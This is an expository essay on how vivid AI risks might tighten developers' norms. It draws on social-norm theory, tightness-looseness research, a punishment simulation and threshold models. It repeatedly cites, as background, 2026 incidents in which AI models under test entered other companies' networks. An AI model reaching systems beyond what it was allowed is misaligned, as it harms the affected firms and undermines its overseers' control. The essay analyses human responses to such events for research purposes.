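# How salient technology risks affect the strictness of norms around AI development

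## What it means for a norm about AI development to become stricter

Besides laws, contracts and their own written policies, companies that build artificial intelligence work under informal rules about how a responsible developer behaves, such as testing a model before selling it and admitting it when a test goes wrong. Social scientists call these informal rules social norms, and some think a group's norms become stricter when the group faces a threat. This raises the question of how a vivid danger from AI affects the norms of the people who build it.

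When developers or the public tolerate less than they did before, their norms about AI development have become stricter. For example, from July 2026 on, AI companies disclosed that models under test had entered the systems of outside companies. A year earlier, an engineer might have left a test machine connected to the internet to save an afternoon's work, and colleagues might not have minded. If those colleagues, or people outside the industry, would be less tolerant of the same shortcut now, their norms have become stricter. But a company can rewrite its rules, and poll results can change, without any change in what colleagues tolerate, so it matters what counts as a norm and which of its features must change for it to become stricter.

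### What makes a rule a social norm

Much of the experimental work on norms uses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account. In her view, a social norm exists when people prefer to follow a rule on the condition that they hold two beliefs, which *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) calls empirical and normative expectations. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others do. A normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do, often along with a belief that they may punish people who don't do it. These others are the person's *reference network*, the people whose conduct and opinions matter to them. For an AI engineer, that probably means colleagues, former colleagues and peers at rival companies much more than the general public. A norm that an occupation holds for its own members is a professional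 norm.

People follow a social norm on the condition that others follow it and think it should be followed. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (Andrighetto and Vriens, 2022) distinguishes norms from habits, such as brushing one's teeth whatever the neighbours do, and from mere regularities, such as people opening umbrellas at the same time because it is raining. Driving on the right is closer to a norm because it depends on what other drivers do, but drivers would do it to avoid a crash even if nobody thought it was proper. Moral rules apply whatever others do, and *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) separates them from social norms by whether others' behaviour works as an excuse. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but "all my fellow soldiers did it" does not excuse an atrocity. By that test, an engineer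 who defends skipping a safety check by pointing out that other labs skip it too is treating the check as a weak social norm.

A norm of testing models for dangerous abilities before release becomes stricter when engineers across several companies begin to expect that their peers run such tests and would think badly of anyone who did not. This can happen without any new document. Personal beliefs, habits, company policies and laws can also change without the norm becoming stricter. An engineer may privately come to believe that the tests are essential, but say nothing and still assume that colleagues find them a nuisance. A team may test every model out of habit because its release software runs the tests automatically, and stop when the software is replaced. Management may write a two-week test into company policy while staff treat it as paperwork and think no worse of a team that gets around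 it. A legislature may require the test, and companies may comply only to avoid the fine.

Laws and policies can influence norms, because seeing others obey a rule changes what people expect. But norms can be measured separately from the law. *Risk, sanctions and norm change* (Vriens, Andrighetto and Tummolini, 2024) did this in Rome during the COVID-19 pandemic. The official rule stayed fixed at a minimum of one metre between people in public places, while residents were repeatedly asked what distance others kept and what distance others thought people should keep. Workplaces also have both formal rules and norms. As Bicchieri notes, contracts formally govern the relation between employer and employee, but reputation, gossip and blacklisting usually influence behaviour more.

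### The parts of strictness

Strictness has two main parts: how narrow the range of accepted behaviour is, and how strongly people disapprove of or punish departures from it. A classic way to measure the range is the return potential model, which the psychologist Jay Jackson described in *A Conceptual and Measurement Model for Norms and Roles*. The researcher lays out a behaviour along a scale, asks members of a group how much they would approve or disapprove of each point, and plots the average answers. For AI, the scale might be weeks of testing before release. If developers used to approve of one week or more but, after an accident, approve only of four weeks or more, the accepted range has narrowed. The curve's distance from neutral, toward either approval or disapproval, shows the *intensity* of feeling, and the closeness of the individual answers to one another shows the *crystallization*,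 or agreement.

Linnan, LaMontagne and colleagues (2005), in *Norms and their relationship to behavior in worksite settings*, applied an adapted version of this method to 2,541 employees at 16 manufacturing sites. Norms about safe work practices and smoking were the most intense of those measured, and the norms about safe work practices were also the most crystallized. The method can therefore detect safety norms within an industry, though factory workers have a more personal stake in such norms than most programmers because they risk serious injury themselves.

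Researchers usually measure the strictness of a whole society's norms across many behaviours and settings. A society's *tightness* is the overall strength of its norms and its intolerance of deviance, and the opposite is *looseness*. *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand, 2011) compared 33 nations. *Study rates 'tight,' 'loose' scenarios in 33 countries* (Catt, 2011) reports that the study surveyed 6,823 people about how appropriate twelve behaviours, such as singing, arguing and eating, were in fifteen settings, such as a bank, a library and a funeral. The fewer of these behaviours people accept in a setting, the less freedom that setting allows.

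Agreement is a slightly different matter. A group could agree perfectly that anything goes, and nobody would call that strict. But without some agreement there is no norm to be strict about, so experimenters often fold it in. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, had players in groups of six state their expectations every day for 28 days, and computed

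norm strength = consistency × accuracy × specificity.

Consistency is how much members' expectations agree. Accuracy is how well those expectations match what others actually do and believe. Specificity is how narrowly the norm defines acceptable behaviour. Because the terms multiply, a group that scores near zero on any one of them has almost no norm. Players choosing at random would have scored 0.424, so the baseline for comparison is that figure rather than zero. The index doesn't measure what the norm demands. An industry with a firm, shared and accurate expectation that everyone ships as fast as possible would score high on it. A stronger norm is therefore not always a safer one, so the direction of each AI norm needs to be checked as well.

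Szekely and colleagues left punishment out of the index and measured it separately at the end, which was sensible because disapproval and punishment don't always go together. Rules about whether and how to punish people who break norms are called *metanorms*. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked people to rate the behaviour in ten scenarios, such as someone listening to music on headphones at a funeral, and four responses to it: an angry remark, gossip, avoiding the person in future, and doing nothing. In every country, the worse people thought the behaviour was, the more appropriate they thought the sanctions were. But countries differed in which sanctions they preferred. Where people rated physical confrontation and ostracism as less appropriate, they rated gossip as more appropriate. A researcher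 who counted only open rebukes at an AI company might therefore conclude that nothing had changed, even while gossip was damaging a careless team's reputation.

People can think a rebuke is appropriate without delivering one. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues, 2024) used separate survey scales for how inappropriate a violation is, how appropriate each response to it is, and how often the respondent confronts, gossips about or shuns people who behave badly. Metanorms, the norms about how to respond to violations, can also shift. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026), participants in Quebec at first preferred to do nothing about violations, but chose punishment more often after watching others punish.

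### Why a poll on slowing AI does not measure a norm

Suppose a pollster asks whether AI development should slow down, and the share answering yes rises after an accident. The pollster has measured an attitude, or what Bicchieri and colleagues call a personal normative belief. The answers contain nothing about what respondents think others do, or what they think others approve of. Bicchieri and colleagues make this complaint about a common type of survey in development work, which covers people's knowledge, attitudes and practices and typically leaves out their expectations of one another. Their own case is child marriage, but the form of their questions carries over easily:

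| What the researcher wants to know | A question for AI developers |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Did your team finish its safety tests before its last release? |
| Personal belief | Is it wrong to release a model before the tests are finished? |
| Empirical expectation | Out of 100 teams at leading companies, how many would finish the tests first? |
| Normative expectation | Out of 100 developers at those companies, how many think it wrong not to? |

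The answers to the second and fourth questions can differ a lot. In an experiment that Bicchieri and colleagues describe, one player proposed how to split $10 with another, who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The proposer could offer an even split, keep $8, or flip a coin to decide between the two. On average, proposers guessed that 79% of responders would call the coin flip fair, but only 52% did. When the proposer deliberately chose to keep $8, 52% of proposers expected most responders to reject the offer, but only a quarter did. Proposers were more likely to choose the coin flip if they thought more responders would find it fair. An opinion poll of the responders would have shown that 52% considered the coin flip fair, but it would have missed the proposers' mistaken guesses, which were what tracked their choices.

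In the extreme case, called *pluralistic ignorance*, nearly everyone privately dislikes a norm but follows it because they think the others approve of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* entry notes that many persistent norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular. If most AI developers wanted a slower pace but each assumed the rest did not, a poll could show a large majority for caution even though the industry's norm was speed. Publishing the poll might then change the norm more than an accident would, because it would correct what developers believe about each other. A signed open letter works similarly.

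Respondents may also answer dishonestly, since few developers will want to tell an interviewer after a public accident that they would skip a test. One remedy is to have each respondent toss a coin in secret, answer "yes" if it lands tails, and answer truthfully if it lands heads. If the question is whether skipping a test is ever acceptable and 20 out of 100 people say no, then about 40 out of 100 hold that view, because about half of those who hold it will have tossed tails and had to answer "yes". When the questions are about what other people do or think, researchers can pay respondents for accurate guesses. To test whether expectations drive behaviour, they can describe a hypothetical workplace, vary what colleagues there do and approve of, and see whether respondents' choices change.

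Attitudes still matter. Andrighetto and Vriens argue that the first people to break with an old norm generally act from personal conviction, and the majority follows once its expectations have changed. They also warn that shared reasons to change often fail to produce change, because moving first puts people at a disadvantage. A poll of attitudes may therefore show that the conditions for a stricter norm exist, but researchers need to ask about expectations to show that the norm is in place.

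### Salience, and the events that produce it

A risk is salient when it holds people's attention. Its probability is how likely the harm is, and its severity is how bad the harm would be. An accident may draw wide news coverage to a risk without changing its probability or severity. It may also be evidence that the harm is more likely than people thought, in which case a stricter norm could be a response to that evidence rather than to the accident's vividness.

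The pandemic survey suggests that the attention a risk gets can be far out of proportion to its probability. In the spring and summer of 2020, Andrighetto and colleagues asked people to guess what share of their province had caught COVID-19. The average guess across countries was about 22%, while confirmed cases averaged around 835 per million, or less than 0.1%. Testing missed many infections, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap. The survey also asked separately how afraid people were, which is closer to salience. Laboratory experiments tend to manipulate probability instead. Szekely and colleagues told players that the chance of a loss was 90% or 60%, so their results bear directly on probability and only indirectly on the effect of a shocking news story.

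The terms for the events themselves are imprecise. On the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, contributors define a *warning shot* as a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse by making people worry more about future catastrophes. No event in the history of AI meets this definition. They note that people also use the phrase more loosely, and the 2026 breaches fit the looser sense of a harmful or alarming event that raises concern about worse events of the same kind. A *warning sign* is a broader term for anything that increases concern about such a risk, including a persuasive book. Political scientists use *focusing event* for a sudden and usually harmful event that brings a problem to the attention of the public and officials at about the same time. The closest term in AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) is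 the "trigger event" of protest theory, a shocking and widely publicised incident that exposes a social problem.

An event can count as a warning sign even if it does little harm and has little to do with the technology in question. The AI Impacts catalogue includes Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, which scientists announced in 1997. Dolly hurt nobody and had little to do with genetically modified crops, yet opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. Mad cow disease was also frightening Europeans in those years, and no one can cleanly divide the effect between the two.

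### Norms that could tighten

Five practices could plausibly count as norms of AI development. Each could be loose or strict, and a warning might tighten some but not others.

| Practice | Loose form | Stricter form |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Teams run the tests they have time for | Release waits for the tests, and colleagues object if it does not |
| Isolating dangerous tests | Staff assume that the test network is closed | Someone outside the team checks before every run |
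| Disclosing incidents | Companies confirm what outsiders have already found | Companies report near misses promptly and unasked |
| Halting a run on a warning | The team notes the odd behaviour and carries on | Anyone may stop the run, and nobody suffers for a false alarm |
| Refusing to race | A company slows down only after its rivals do | A company keeps its pace when a rival pulls ahead |

Refusing to race is the hardest of these to sustain, because a company that holds back alone may lose. On Bicchieri's analysis of cooperation, a norm would have to change how companies rank the possible outcomes. Without a norm, two rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each company's best outcome is to race while the other holds back, followed by mutual restraint, mutual racing, and holding back alone. Both companies race because each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If breaking a norm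 does enough damage to a company's reputation, staffing and goodwill, racing against a restrained rival falls from best to third, and mutual restraint becomes best. But mutual racing, now second, is also stable, because holding back alone is still worst. Each company's choice therefore still depends on what it expects the other to do, and a frightening event can lead it to expect either more restraint or more racing.

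There are three main views of what happens when an event makes a technology's risks salient. Tightness-looseness theory, which traces the strictness of a society's norms to the threats it has faced, implies that danger strengthens norms in general, including those unrelated to the danger. A rival view holds that people tighten only the norms they believe will avert the particular harm and leave most others as they were. The third view is that a warning may change nothing, or make matters worse by leading people to draw the wrong lesson or by speeding up a race to develop AI.

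## The view that threat tightens norms in general

When a river floods or an enemy invades, a group's survival can depend on many people coordinating their actions. Tightness-looseness theory starts from this need. The psychologist Michele Gelfand, who has led much of the research on the theory, said in an interview, Behavioral Scientist's *Tight and Loose Cultures*, that "cultures that have threat need rules to coordinate to survive". Groups that face little danger can be permissive.

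If the theory is right, a frightening AI accident would make developers stricter about safety tests and also about things unrelated to safety, such as how people dress for meetings or format their code.

### Why threatened groups would need strict norms

In the 1960s the anthropologist Pertti Pelto compared 21 traditional societies. Some, such as the Hutterites, had strong norms and punished violations severely, while others, such as the !Kung of southern Africa, were more permissive. Pelto speculated that the tight societies had more people per square mile and depended more on crops. Later researchers found a similar pattern in child-rearing. The Temne of Sierra Leone, who had to coordinate to grow their crops, raised their children strictly, and the children conformed. The Inuit, who hunted and fished, were lenient, and their children conformed less.

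Gelfand and colleagues extended this reasoning to other dangers. Strong norms reduce chaos where people live close together, and they help a society manage scarce resources, respond to disasters, defend its territory and contain disease. Each of these dangers makes poor coordination more harmful, so the group gains more from clear rules and from punishing people who ignore them. The researchers describe these links as only probabilistic, because two societies can find different solutions to the same threat.

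In this account, strictness then spreads through a whole society. Threatened nations build institutions that limit dissent and punish crime harshly. Everyday settings such as offices and parks allow fewer kinds of behaviour. People in such settings become more cautious and better at controlling their impulses, which makes the norms easier to maintain.

### Evidence from nations, small societies and social classes

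The 33-nation survey tested this by asking people how well six statements described their country. The statements were that there are many norms people are supposed to follow, that expectations are clear in most situations, that people agree about what is appropriate, that people have a lot of freedom to decide how to behave (scored in reverse), that others strongly disapprove of inappropriate behaviour, and that people almost always comply. Because respondents rated their country rather than their own opinions, the scale comes closer than an attitude poll to measuring expectations in Bicchieri's sense.

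On the resulting index, Ukraine scored lowest at 1.6 and Pakistan highest at 12.3, with the United States at 5.1 and Singapore at 10.4. Tighter nations had faced more threats of many kinds, even after Gelfand and colleagues controlled for national wealth:

| Threat | Correlation with tightness |
|---|---|
| Population density in the year 1500 | 0.77 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.61 |
| Food deprivation | 0.52 |
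| Floods, cyclones, droughts and similar disasters | 0.47 |
| Territorial threats from neighbours, 1918–2001 | 0.41 |
| Historical prevalence of disease-causing organisms | 0.36 |

A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. With only 33 nations, the smaller correlations are imprecise. Tight nations were also more likely to keep the death penalty, and they had fewer burglaries and more accurate public clocks. The answers date from 2000 to 2003 and come from about 200 people per nation, roughly half of them students, so they don't represent whole populations. But the nations' scores among students and among working adults were closely correlated, at 0.83.

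Jackson, Gelfand and Ember (2020), in *A global analysis of cultural tightness in non-industrial societies*, looked for the same pattern in 86 societies from between the 17th and 20th centuries (dates from Maryland Today). They used ethnographic descriptions to rate how strict each society was about law and ethics, gender, raising children, marriage, sexuality, and funerals and mourning. Societies that had faced more disease, warfare, food scarcity and population pressure tended to be tighter. More complex societies, which have more people to coordinate, also tended to be tighter. The ratings in the six areas correlated closely enough to form a single factor. This is some of the best evidence that tightness is general, because it extends to areas such as mourning customs, which have no obvious role in preventing famine.

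Researchers have also applied the theory to social classes within countries. Across 57 countries, people from lower classes were less tolerant of norm violations and more inclined to punish them. The proposed explanation is again threat, since people with little money are more exposed to unemployment, debt and crime, watch more for danger, and pass their strictness on to their children. An experiment also found that lower-class contexts increase the need for tightness. Comparing people within a country removes differences in national history, but social classes also differ in education and many other ways besides threat. If the pattern extends to occupations, well-paid AI engineers who can easily find another job would have fairly loose norms to begin with.

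### How punishers can thrive under threat

These correlations don't explain why anyone in a threatened group would punish others. Punishing takes effort, and people who leave it to others enjoy the benefits anyway. In the simple model that De, Nau and Gelfand (2017) describe in *Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms*, people who never punish do slightly better than people who do, so the punishers die out, and then those who contribute nothing to the group take over. Roos, Gelfand and colleagues (2015), in *Societal threat and cultural variation in the strength of social norms*, tested whether threat helps punishers, using a computer simulation in which they can survive.

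The simulated people, called agents, live on a 50-by-50 grid and play a public goods game with their neighbors. Each agent in a group can contribute 1 to a common pot. The pot triples, and everyone in the group gets an equal share, even those who contributed nothing. If all four members contribute, each gets 3 back, a profit of 2. But an agent gets back only 0.75 of each unit it contributes, so a selfish agent does better by contributing nothing.

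An agent's strategy has two parts. In the game, it can always contribute, never contribute, or be *opportunistic*, contributing only if the other members' reputations for punishing make that more profitable. After the game, it can punish only non-contributors (*responsible* punishment), only contributors (*antisocial* punishment), everyone, or nobody. Each punishment reduces the punisher's payoff by 0.5 and the target's by 1.5. Because the target loses more than it would by contributing, opportunists contribute whenever responsible punishers outnumber antisocial ones in their group.

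Threat enters the model as a loss of income. In each round every agent receives a base income of 30, and the threat takes away an amount τ. If the agent's games bring in x, its total payoff is

p = 30 − τ + x,

and its chance of getting to reproduce in that round is

f(p) = 1 − e^(−0.1p).

This curve is steep when p is low and flat when p is high, so an increase in p makes more difference when p is low, just as a person's first meal of the day helps them more than the fifth. An agent reproduces by placing a copy of its strategy in an empty square next to it, which can represent people learning from one another as well as having children. Each round, every agent also has a 10% chance of switching to a random strategy and a 10% chance of dying.

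For example, take a group of three opportunists and one agent that always pays. Suppose that one of the opportunists is a responsible punisher and that nobody else punishes. All four then pay and gain 2 each, and the punisher bears no cost because there is nobody to fine. An agent plays four games a round, so four games like this bring in 8. Without the punisher, the opportunists keep their money, the pot grows only from 1 to 3, and each opportunist receives 0.75, or 3 over four games. Having a punisher in the group is therefore worth 5 to an opportunist, but how much that helps depends on the threat:

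| Threat | Payoff without / with a punisher | Chance of reproducing without / with a punisher |
|---|---|---|
| Low (τ = 5) | 28 / 33 | 94% / 96% |
| High (τ = 25) | 8 / 13 | 55% / 73% |

When threat is low, agents do well whether or not there is a punisher nearby, so random switching maintains a mix of strategies. When threat is high, agents near a punisher reproduce about a third more often. Because copies are placed next to the original, clusters of responsible punishers form and grow until they cover most of the grid. Threat does not reduce the payoff that punishers give up. With this curve, raising τ from 5 to 25 multiplies every difference in the chance of reproducing by about 7.4, including differences due to that lost payoff. These differences then outweigh the random switching.

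In a model by Roos and colleagues, cooperation and responsible punishment both increased with threat, based on averages of 50 runs of 5,000 rounds at each threat level. Without punishment, only about half of the agents' actions were cooperative. The effect of threat also held in other games, including one in which agents only had to match each other, like drivers choosing a side of the road. When the researchers suddenly raised the threat level, τ, from 5 to 25, norms strengthened quickly, and when they lowered it again, norms weakened more gradually. Roos and colleagues expect organisations that deal with great danger, such as armies and nuclear power plants, to develop stronger norms in the same way.

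As De and colleagues point out, models this simple cannot forecast exact numbers. This one is also an imperfect guide to how a salient risk affects norms. Threat affects its agents only by making them poorer, not through fear or news coverage. An AI incident that costs developers no income would leave τ unchanged, however much attention it received. The agents also play only one game, so the model can explain why a threatened group enforces cooperation, but not why the group would become stricter about unrelated matters.

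### Why unrelated norms might tighten too

People may become stricter about unrelated matters because they use norms as a guide when they are uncertain. Those who feel they lack control over their lives tend to want more structure and a tighter culture, and any clear rule provides some structure. After a confusing accident, engineers who don't know which of their practices was at fault might hold more firmly to all of them.

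Complying with norms may also become a general habit. Gelfand and colleagues found that people in nations with more restrictive everyday settings were more cautious and dutiful, had better impulse control and monitored their own behaviour more. Someone who has learned to expect punishment for mistakes in one setting would probably be careful in others too. An engineer who gets used to having a colleague check every test run, for example, might also become more careful about deadlines. However, if people in tight nations were generally readier to comply, campaigns that tell people what others do or approve of should work better there, and the preprint *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* found that they do not.

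General tightening would have drawbacks as well as benefits. Tight societies tend to have less crime, more self-control and better coordination, while loose ones tend to be more tolerant, creative and open to change. In China, looser provinces produce more radical innovations and tighter ones more incremental improvements. As norms in the United States loosened over 200 years, the country produced more patents and feature films, but debt and teenage pregnancy also increased. If a scare tightened all the norms of AI development, companies might have fewer accidents, but they might also have fewer new ideas, including ideas about safety. Engineers might also find it harder to dissent, and so be less likely to report problems.

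### What the theory implies for an AI incident

These studies are about nations, classes and simulated agents, so any prediction about AI developers is an inference. The most natural prediction is that if an incident made developers feel threatened, they would expect more of each other and punish lapses more, with the biggest changes among those who felt most threatened. Their norms would tighten quickly, then loosen slowly once the danger seemed to have passed. But the rival view, that people tighten only the norms that bear on the danger, also allows for much of this. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to ask about norms unrelated to safety, such as punctuality, before and after an incident. If developers became less tolerant of untested releases but no less tolerant of lateness, that would count against general tightening.

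Proponents of the theory accept that norms sometimes fail to tighten when the danger is real, and they say this happens when something keeps people from perceiving the danger. By October 2020, loose nations had suffered more than five times as many COVID-19 cases as tight ones and eight times as many deaths. Yet only 50% of people in loose cultures said they were very scared of the virus, compared with 70% in tight ones. The proposed reasons are that loose societies have had less experience of danger, that germs are invisible, and that leaders such as Donald Trump and Boris Johnson played down the risk. Conversely, when politicians exaggerate or invent a threat, people may want stricter norms than they need.

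People could plausibly underestimate or overestimate a threat from AI. Outsiders can't directly see a model enter another company's network, and the company that was testing it has reasons to play the incident down. Rivals and campaigners may have reasons to exaggerate it. But the idea that threat signals can be blocked also makes the theory harder to test, because if norms did not tighten after an accident, its proponents could argue that something had blocked the signal. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure how threatened developers felt separately from how strict their norms became.

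### From differences between societies to change over time

Most of this evidence compares different societies at one time, so it is a poor guide to what happens when one society becomes more threatened. Ukraine and Pakistan differ in many ways besides the dangers they have faced. For instance, an autocratic government might both enforce strict norms and provoke its neighbours. Gelfand and colleagues acknowledge that causation probably runs both ways and needs more study.

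Norms do not always move together over time. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) compared recent survey answers with answers from twenty years earlier. Norms had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour, a change that a single level of tightness cannot describe. Their explanation also relies more on moral values than on threat. Across 90 societies, norms varied with how much priority people gave to concerns such as harm and fairness to individuals, compared with concerns that bind groups together, such as loyalty and authority.

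The threats in the 33-nation study were also mostly chronic. A society that was crowded in 1500 has had five centuries to adapt its institutions and the way it brings up children, whereas developers respond to an accident within weeks or months. Proponents can point to the simulation, in which norms tightened soon after a sudden rise in threat, but the threat in that run stayed high afterwards, more like a long drought than a single accident. They can also point to the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, after which the people most affected wanted more tightness than others did. In experiments, people who had just read newspaper articles about terrorism or overcrowding judged deviant behaviour less justifiable.

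But these studies measured attitudes rather than expectations. The month-long experiment by Szekely and colleagues is a better test because it varied the risk and measured expectations directly. The survey of 43 countries before and early in the pandemic found that tightness had, if anything, slightly decreased.

### Whether tightness is a single thing

The 2026 preprint *Strict norms and perceived cultural tightness have distinct societal consequences* raises a more basic problem, which is that earlier work treated two different things as one. *Perceived tightness* is people's shared impression of how orderly their society is, and *norm strictness* is how far its norms actually restrict behaviour. In data from 25,000 people in 83 societies, the correlation between the two was only 0.10. Singapore, for example, had the highest perceived tightness but was among the dozen or so least strict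 societies.

The supplement to *Strict norms and perceived cultural tightness* reports a similar result from the raw data of the original 33-nation study. The correlation between the six-item scale and the restrictiveness of everyday settings was 0.05, whereas Gelfand and colleagues had reported 0.55. They had first adjusted each person's answers for that person's average answer, because people in some countries agree with survey statements more readily than in others. The reanalysis omitted this adjustment, which may explain some of the gap, although Gelfand and colleagues wrote that the adjustment did not change their results substantially.

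The link between threat and strict norms holds despite this criticism. In the reanalysis, norm strictness correlated at 0.64 with the prevalence of disease-causing organisms and at 0.65 with child mortality, while perceived tightness had almost no relation to either. But the theory's explanation for the link is less well supported. If threatened societies adopt strict norms because these help them coordinate, strict societies should have coped better with the pandemic. Instead they had higher COVID-19 mortality. Societies with high perceived tightness had lower COVID-19 mortality and less homicide and obesity. Disease and child mortality are also signs of poverty, and the strict societies tend to be less democratic. Poverty or a lack of political freedom might therefore explain strict norms just as well as threat does.

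Some evidence does suggest that the six-item scale measures more than an impression. In a separate survey, people in nations that scored high on the scale rated acts such as fare-dodging and cheating on taxes as less justifiable. Across 45 American states, residents' answers to the scale correlated at 0.69 with an index of tightness that draws on punishments, legal restrictions and religiosity. But laws and punishments are not norms, and American states have more in common with each other than the 83 societies do.

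People may also find a country tight because it is strict in some areas, even if it is lax in others. Eriksson, Hazin and colleagues (2022) note in *Domain-specific tightness* that people generally perceive Sweden as relatively tight, although it is very permissive about sexual relations and gender roles. The paper also compares perceptions of Sweden and the United States in six other areas, where Sweden seemed tighter only for particular kinds of norm. In the 86 non-industrial societies, by contrast, strictness in one area went with strictness in others. If the AI industry is more like Sweden, a survey that used only a version of the six-item scale could be misleading. After an accident, developers might report that their industry had become more orderly while they went on tolerating the same shortcuts.

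## The view that norms hold steady or change only where they meet the danger

On one view, a norm can survive a shock that changes many people's opinions. Norms depend on what people expect of others, so someone who privately changes their mind has little reason to act differently until they think others have changed their minds too. An accident can therefore worry every developer at a company without changing how any of them treats a colleague who skips a test. A related view, selective tightening, is that people strengthen only the norms they believe will avert the danger.

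*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that some norms stay fixed for decades, even after they have become harmful, while others change quickly. The same process can produce both outcomes. People are more likely to adopt a norm the more common it is, which protects established norms but also speeds up the spread of a new one once enough people have adopted it.

### One hundred researchers and an untested release

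Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) models decisions that depend on how many other people have already made them. A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must act before that person will. The main example is a riot, but the model also applies to strikes, votes and leaving a boring lecture.

Suppose a company releases an AI model without testing it, and 100 AI researchers privately disapprove. A researcher who condemns the release in public might lose a job or a friend, but the risk falls as more people speak. Each researcher has a threshold, the number of others who must speak first, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one researcher at each. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks, which prompts the one with threshold 1, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have condemned the release.

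Suppose the researcher whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2. One person still speaks, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet the number of people who speak has fallen from 100 to 1. A journalist would probably report a revolt across the industry in the first case and one eccentric dissenter in the second. Granovetter warns that a group's behaviour is a poor guide to what its members want.

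In the stalled group, a scare could also change many opinions and leave the norm intact. Suppose an accident frightens the 90 researchers with thresholds of 10 or more, and their thresholds fall by half. Still only one person speaks, because everyone else needs at least two people to speak first. But if any other researcher speaks up, perhaps because a reporter called, the researchers with a threshold of 2 will follow, and soon everyone will.

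In general, if r(t) is the share of people who have acted by time t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or less, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when F(r) = r. Real thresholds probably cluster around an average instead of being evenly spaced, but the outcome can be just as fragile. Granovetter tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25 out of 100. When the standard deviation was below about 12.2, no more than about six people joined. Just above that figure, nearly everyone did.

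Friendships also affect whether people speak. A researcher might wait to speak until half of 100 colleagues have, but give friends twice the weight of other colleagues. If 48 colleagues have spoken, including 15 of the researcher's 20 friends, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the researcher speaks too.

Granovetter assumed that people apply their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who made mistakes about 3% of the time on average, by acting too early or failing to act. They used the bell curve at its critical point. Without mistakes, only a quarter of the groups of 100 reached nearly full participation, and the rest stalled. With mistakes, the groups reached full participation within about 25 steps, because somebody eventually acted early and closed the gap. In groups of ten, outcomes stayed hard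 to predict.

This suggests that a norm among thousands of engineers would not last long if most of them were nearly ready to abandon it. But if the norm depends on the heads of a few leading companies, one or two people could decide whether it changes.

Researchers could fit the threshold model to almost any outcome afterwards by choosing suitable thresholds, and Granovetter leaves open where the thresholds come from. Researchers could test the model more fairly by asking developers, before any incident, how many colleagues would have to object to an untested release before they would object themselves. If public criticism after an accident then rose in step with private worry, with no stalls or sudden jumps, expectations about others would matter less than the model implies.

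### Why a public alarm may matter more than private worry

People facing danger can show a form of pluralistic ignorance, in which each person hides their worry and assumes the others' calm is real. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. When all three people in the room were real participants, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

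In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this experiment to explain what fire alarms do. Yudkowsky argues that smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. People leave when they hear an alarm because it creates *common knowledge*: everyone knows about it, and knows that everyone else knows, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. In the example of the 100 researchers, an alarm would be like telling all of them at once that several others were about to speak.

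Yudkowsky argues that there will be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, because people can always dispute the signs. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the main lesson was that chess needed less general intelligence than people had thought. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can miss the signs. Two years before he helped build the first aeroplane, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away. Some leading AI researchers had said they would believe AGI was near once AI seemed smart in conversation, which Yudkowsky thought would be too late. A later comment under the essay supports his point that the signs can be disputed, because the reader said that ChatGPT already seemed smart in conversation and asked whether that made it an AGI.

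But the essay is about how people will recognise that AGI is near, and accidents leave less room for dispute. When a company admits that its model entered another firm's network, people have less to argue about than they did with Deep Blue, though they can still disagree about what the incident implies for future AI. An accident may therefore alarm people into adopting a narrow norm, such as isolating dangerous tests, but not into slowing AI development.

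Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts disputes the account of fire alarms itself. Grace (2021) points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people sitting with actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and responded readily to a person in a vest. Grace accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but thinks it only slows the growth of concern. For example, one person might ask whether anyone else can smell smoke, another might get up to look, and the group would gradually become more worried.

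Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, began with a few researchers who worried about certain experiments. It grew until it led to the Asilomar conference, although some scientists opposed those researchers to the end. Countries banned ozone-destroying chemicals after a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, but smaller groups had already been worried enough to investigate.

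Grace also notes that people build alarms. Students leave a dormitory when the alarm rings partly because the university wrote a procedure in advance, when nobody could accuse it of panicking. An AI company could likewise decide beforehand which test results would halt a release. Practice may also matter. Another of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that people have taken part in fire drills since childhood.

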